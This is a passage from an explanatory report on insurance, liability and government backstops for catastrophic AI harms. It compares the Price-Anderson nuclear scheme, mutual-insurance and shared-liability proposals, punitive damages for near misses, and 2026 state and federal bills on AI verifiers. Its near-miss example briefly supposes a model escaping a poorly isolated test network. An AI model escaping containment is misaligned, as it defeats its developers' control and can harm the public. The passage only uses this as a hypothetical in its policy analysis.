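The law would also have to define which failures count, how large the losses must be, and who certifies them. CSIS points to the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers for years over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

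### Dividing a $30 billion loss

If an accident at an American nuclear plant did $30 billion of damage to the public, ANI would pay $500 million and reactor owners about $15.8 billion. The owners would pay over more than six years, because the law limits the main contribution to $24.7 million per reactor each year. Victims would depend on Congress for the remaining $13.7 billion. If the company at fault owned only one reactor, it would pay $165.9 million, or about half a percent of the damage, though it would also lose its plant.

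Suppose one of five AI developers has $5 billion in assets and does $30 billion of damage. For the backstop, the table assumes that the five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion industry pool and that the developer at fault has no further liability.

| Arrangement | Insurer or mutual | Developer at fault | Other four developers | Government or unpaid victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | None | $5 billion | None | $25 billion |
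| Trout's mandate, $2 billion policy | $2 billion | $5 billion | None | $23 billion |
| Friedman's shared liability | None | $5 billion | $25 billion | None |
| CSIS-style backstop | $0.5 billion | $4 billion | $16 billion | $9.5 billion |

Suppose a safeguard would cut the annual chance of this accident from 0.2% to 0.1%, which is worth $30 million a year. Without a scheme, the developer would save only $5 million of that. Under the backstop, it would save $4 million and the other developers would save $16 million between them. Under Friedman's plan, the five developers together would save the whole $30 million. If the safeguard cost $25 million a year, they would have a reason to pay for it jointly under Friedman's plan, but not under the backstop.

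The government could change that by charging for its layer. A fair annual fee for $9.5 billion of cover would be $19 million at the higher risk and $9.5 million at the lower one. If the fee fell when a developer installed the safeguard, the developer and its insurers would again stand to gain the full $30 million.

Trout's mandate would leave most of this loss unpaid, but the mutual would have experts working to prevent it. Friedman's plan would create a larger financial incentive. Friedman doesn't say who would inspect the developers, but expects them to form mutuals and agree on audits. The two proposals would work well together.

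### Damages for near misses

Weil would use the courts to charge for disasters that haven't happened. If a small accident showed that a developer had risked something far worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect that larger risk. In a simplified version,

extra damages = (chance of catastrophe × its cost) / chance of the small accident

Suppose a poorly isolated test network has a 1% annual chance of letting a model escape and do minor damage, and a 0.001% annual chance of contributing to a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $10 million a year to expected harm, so after a minor escape the court would add $1 billion to the damages. A developer that could pay would then have the right incentive to isolate its tests, as would an insurer that covered these damages.

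Trout objects that this would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might be unconstitutional. Courts would have to estimate tiny probabilities case by case, and developers might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than better safeguards. This approach also conflicts with insurance, since limiting punitive damages would, as Trout and colleagues note, make developers' liability easier to insure.

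### Objections and replies

Critics of Price-Anderson say that its cap subsidises nuclear power by sparing operators the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while the cap for a similar accident at three American reactors would be $47.8 billion. A cheap guarantee for AI could likewise encourage developers to take more risk. Trout thinks national compensation funds create the worst incentives. The American fund for oil spills, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax per barrel, regardless of a company's safety record.

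Supporters reply that taxpayers would pay for a disaster anyway, so the government should at least demand fees and safety measures beforehand. That argument is convincing only if the backstop's terms depend on safety. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if AI losses stayed small enough for private insurers to cover. But a guarantee can make developers less careful even if the government never pays out.

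The largest developers might prefer to insure themselves through a captive. A captive preserves the incentive to take care if the company could pay for the whole loss, and forcing such a company to buy outside insurance could weaken that incentive. Trout would ban captives anyway, because they don't address overconfidence, the race to release products or the shortage of shared research. The mutual might also be too small to work without the richest developers. The ban is therefore easier to justify when the alternative is a mutual that inspects its members and funds research than when it is an ordinary insurer that only pays claims.

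Compulsory insurance would also let insurers decide who may build advanced AI. CSIS acknowledges that private insurers are not democratically accountable. A mutual run by the leading developers could charge a new competitor too much or refuse to cover it. Trout suggests regulating premiums, and a right to appeal a refusal would help too.

Insurers could lobby for weaker liability laws. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more when a defendant has insurance, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found little sign of insurers' influence. But that study concerned ordinary insurers, and a mutual owned by AI developers would have both insurers' and developers' reasons to lobby. It might also resist better safety standards if its members were liable only for falling below common practice, a motive that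 strict liability would remove.

Governments might also leave safety to insurers and never build expertise of their own. Trout takes this worry seriously, but argues that insurers can test rules that governments later adopt, as happened with airbags. Private and public oversight have worked together in nuclear power, where INPO was able to force out those executives partly because it could take its warnings to a regulator with the power to act.

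### Bills and laws

The main American bills would expand liability or verification without requiring developers to buy insurance. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* offered legislators a model strict-liability bill. The bill would apply to the most powerful general-purpose models when they cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. Its key provisions don't include compulsory cover, so a start-up could still owe far more than it could pay.

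Other bills would license independent verification organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. CSIS, whose report the nonprofit behind this idea paid for, described their status in September:

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-100 | Signed in June 2026; pilot starts July 2027 | Licenses up to five verifiers; a voluntary check counts as evidence in court |
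| Ohio's House Bill 628 | In committee in early August 2026 | Courts would presume that a verified system's developer isn't liable |
| California's Senate Bill 813 | Under consideration | Certified systems would get protection from liability |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Large developers would need a verifier's review every six months |

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers and, like Zeltser, compares these verifiers to credit-rating agencies. CSIS replies that the verifiers would need a public licence and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. These rules make corruption less likely, but a verifier would still want to keep its customers.

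Verification could give insurers the information they need to price safeguards, but legal protection for verified systems could give them less reason to do so. Under Ohio's bill, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, deception of the verifier or concealment of serious risks. If a verified model did $100 million of damage through an honest mistake, the developer's insurer would probably pay nothing. This would give the developer a strong reason to pass the check but leave its insurer with little reason to pay for further safety work.

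Illinois and New York already require outside audits of leading developers, but they don't license the auditors or give the results any legal effect. Illinois also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which could supply some of the data that insurers lack. For three years, the federal draft would block state laws on developing AI models, though not those on using them. It could block the Illinois and New York rules, but Connecticut's voluntary pilot could probably continue.
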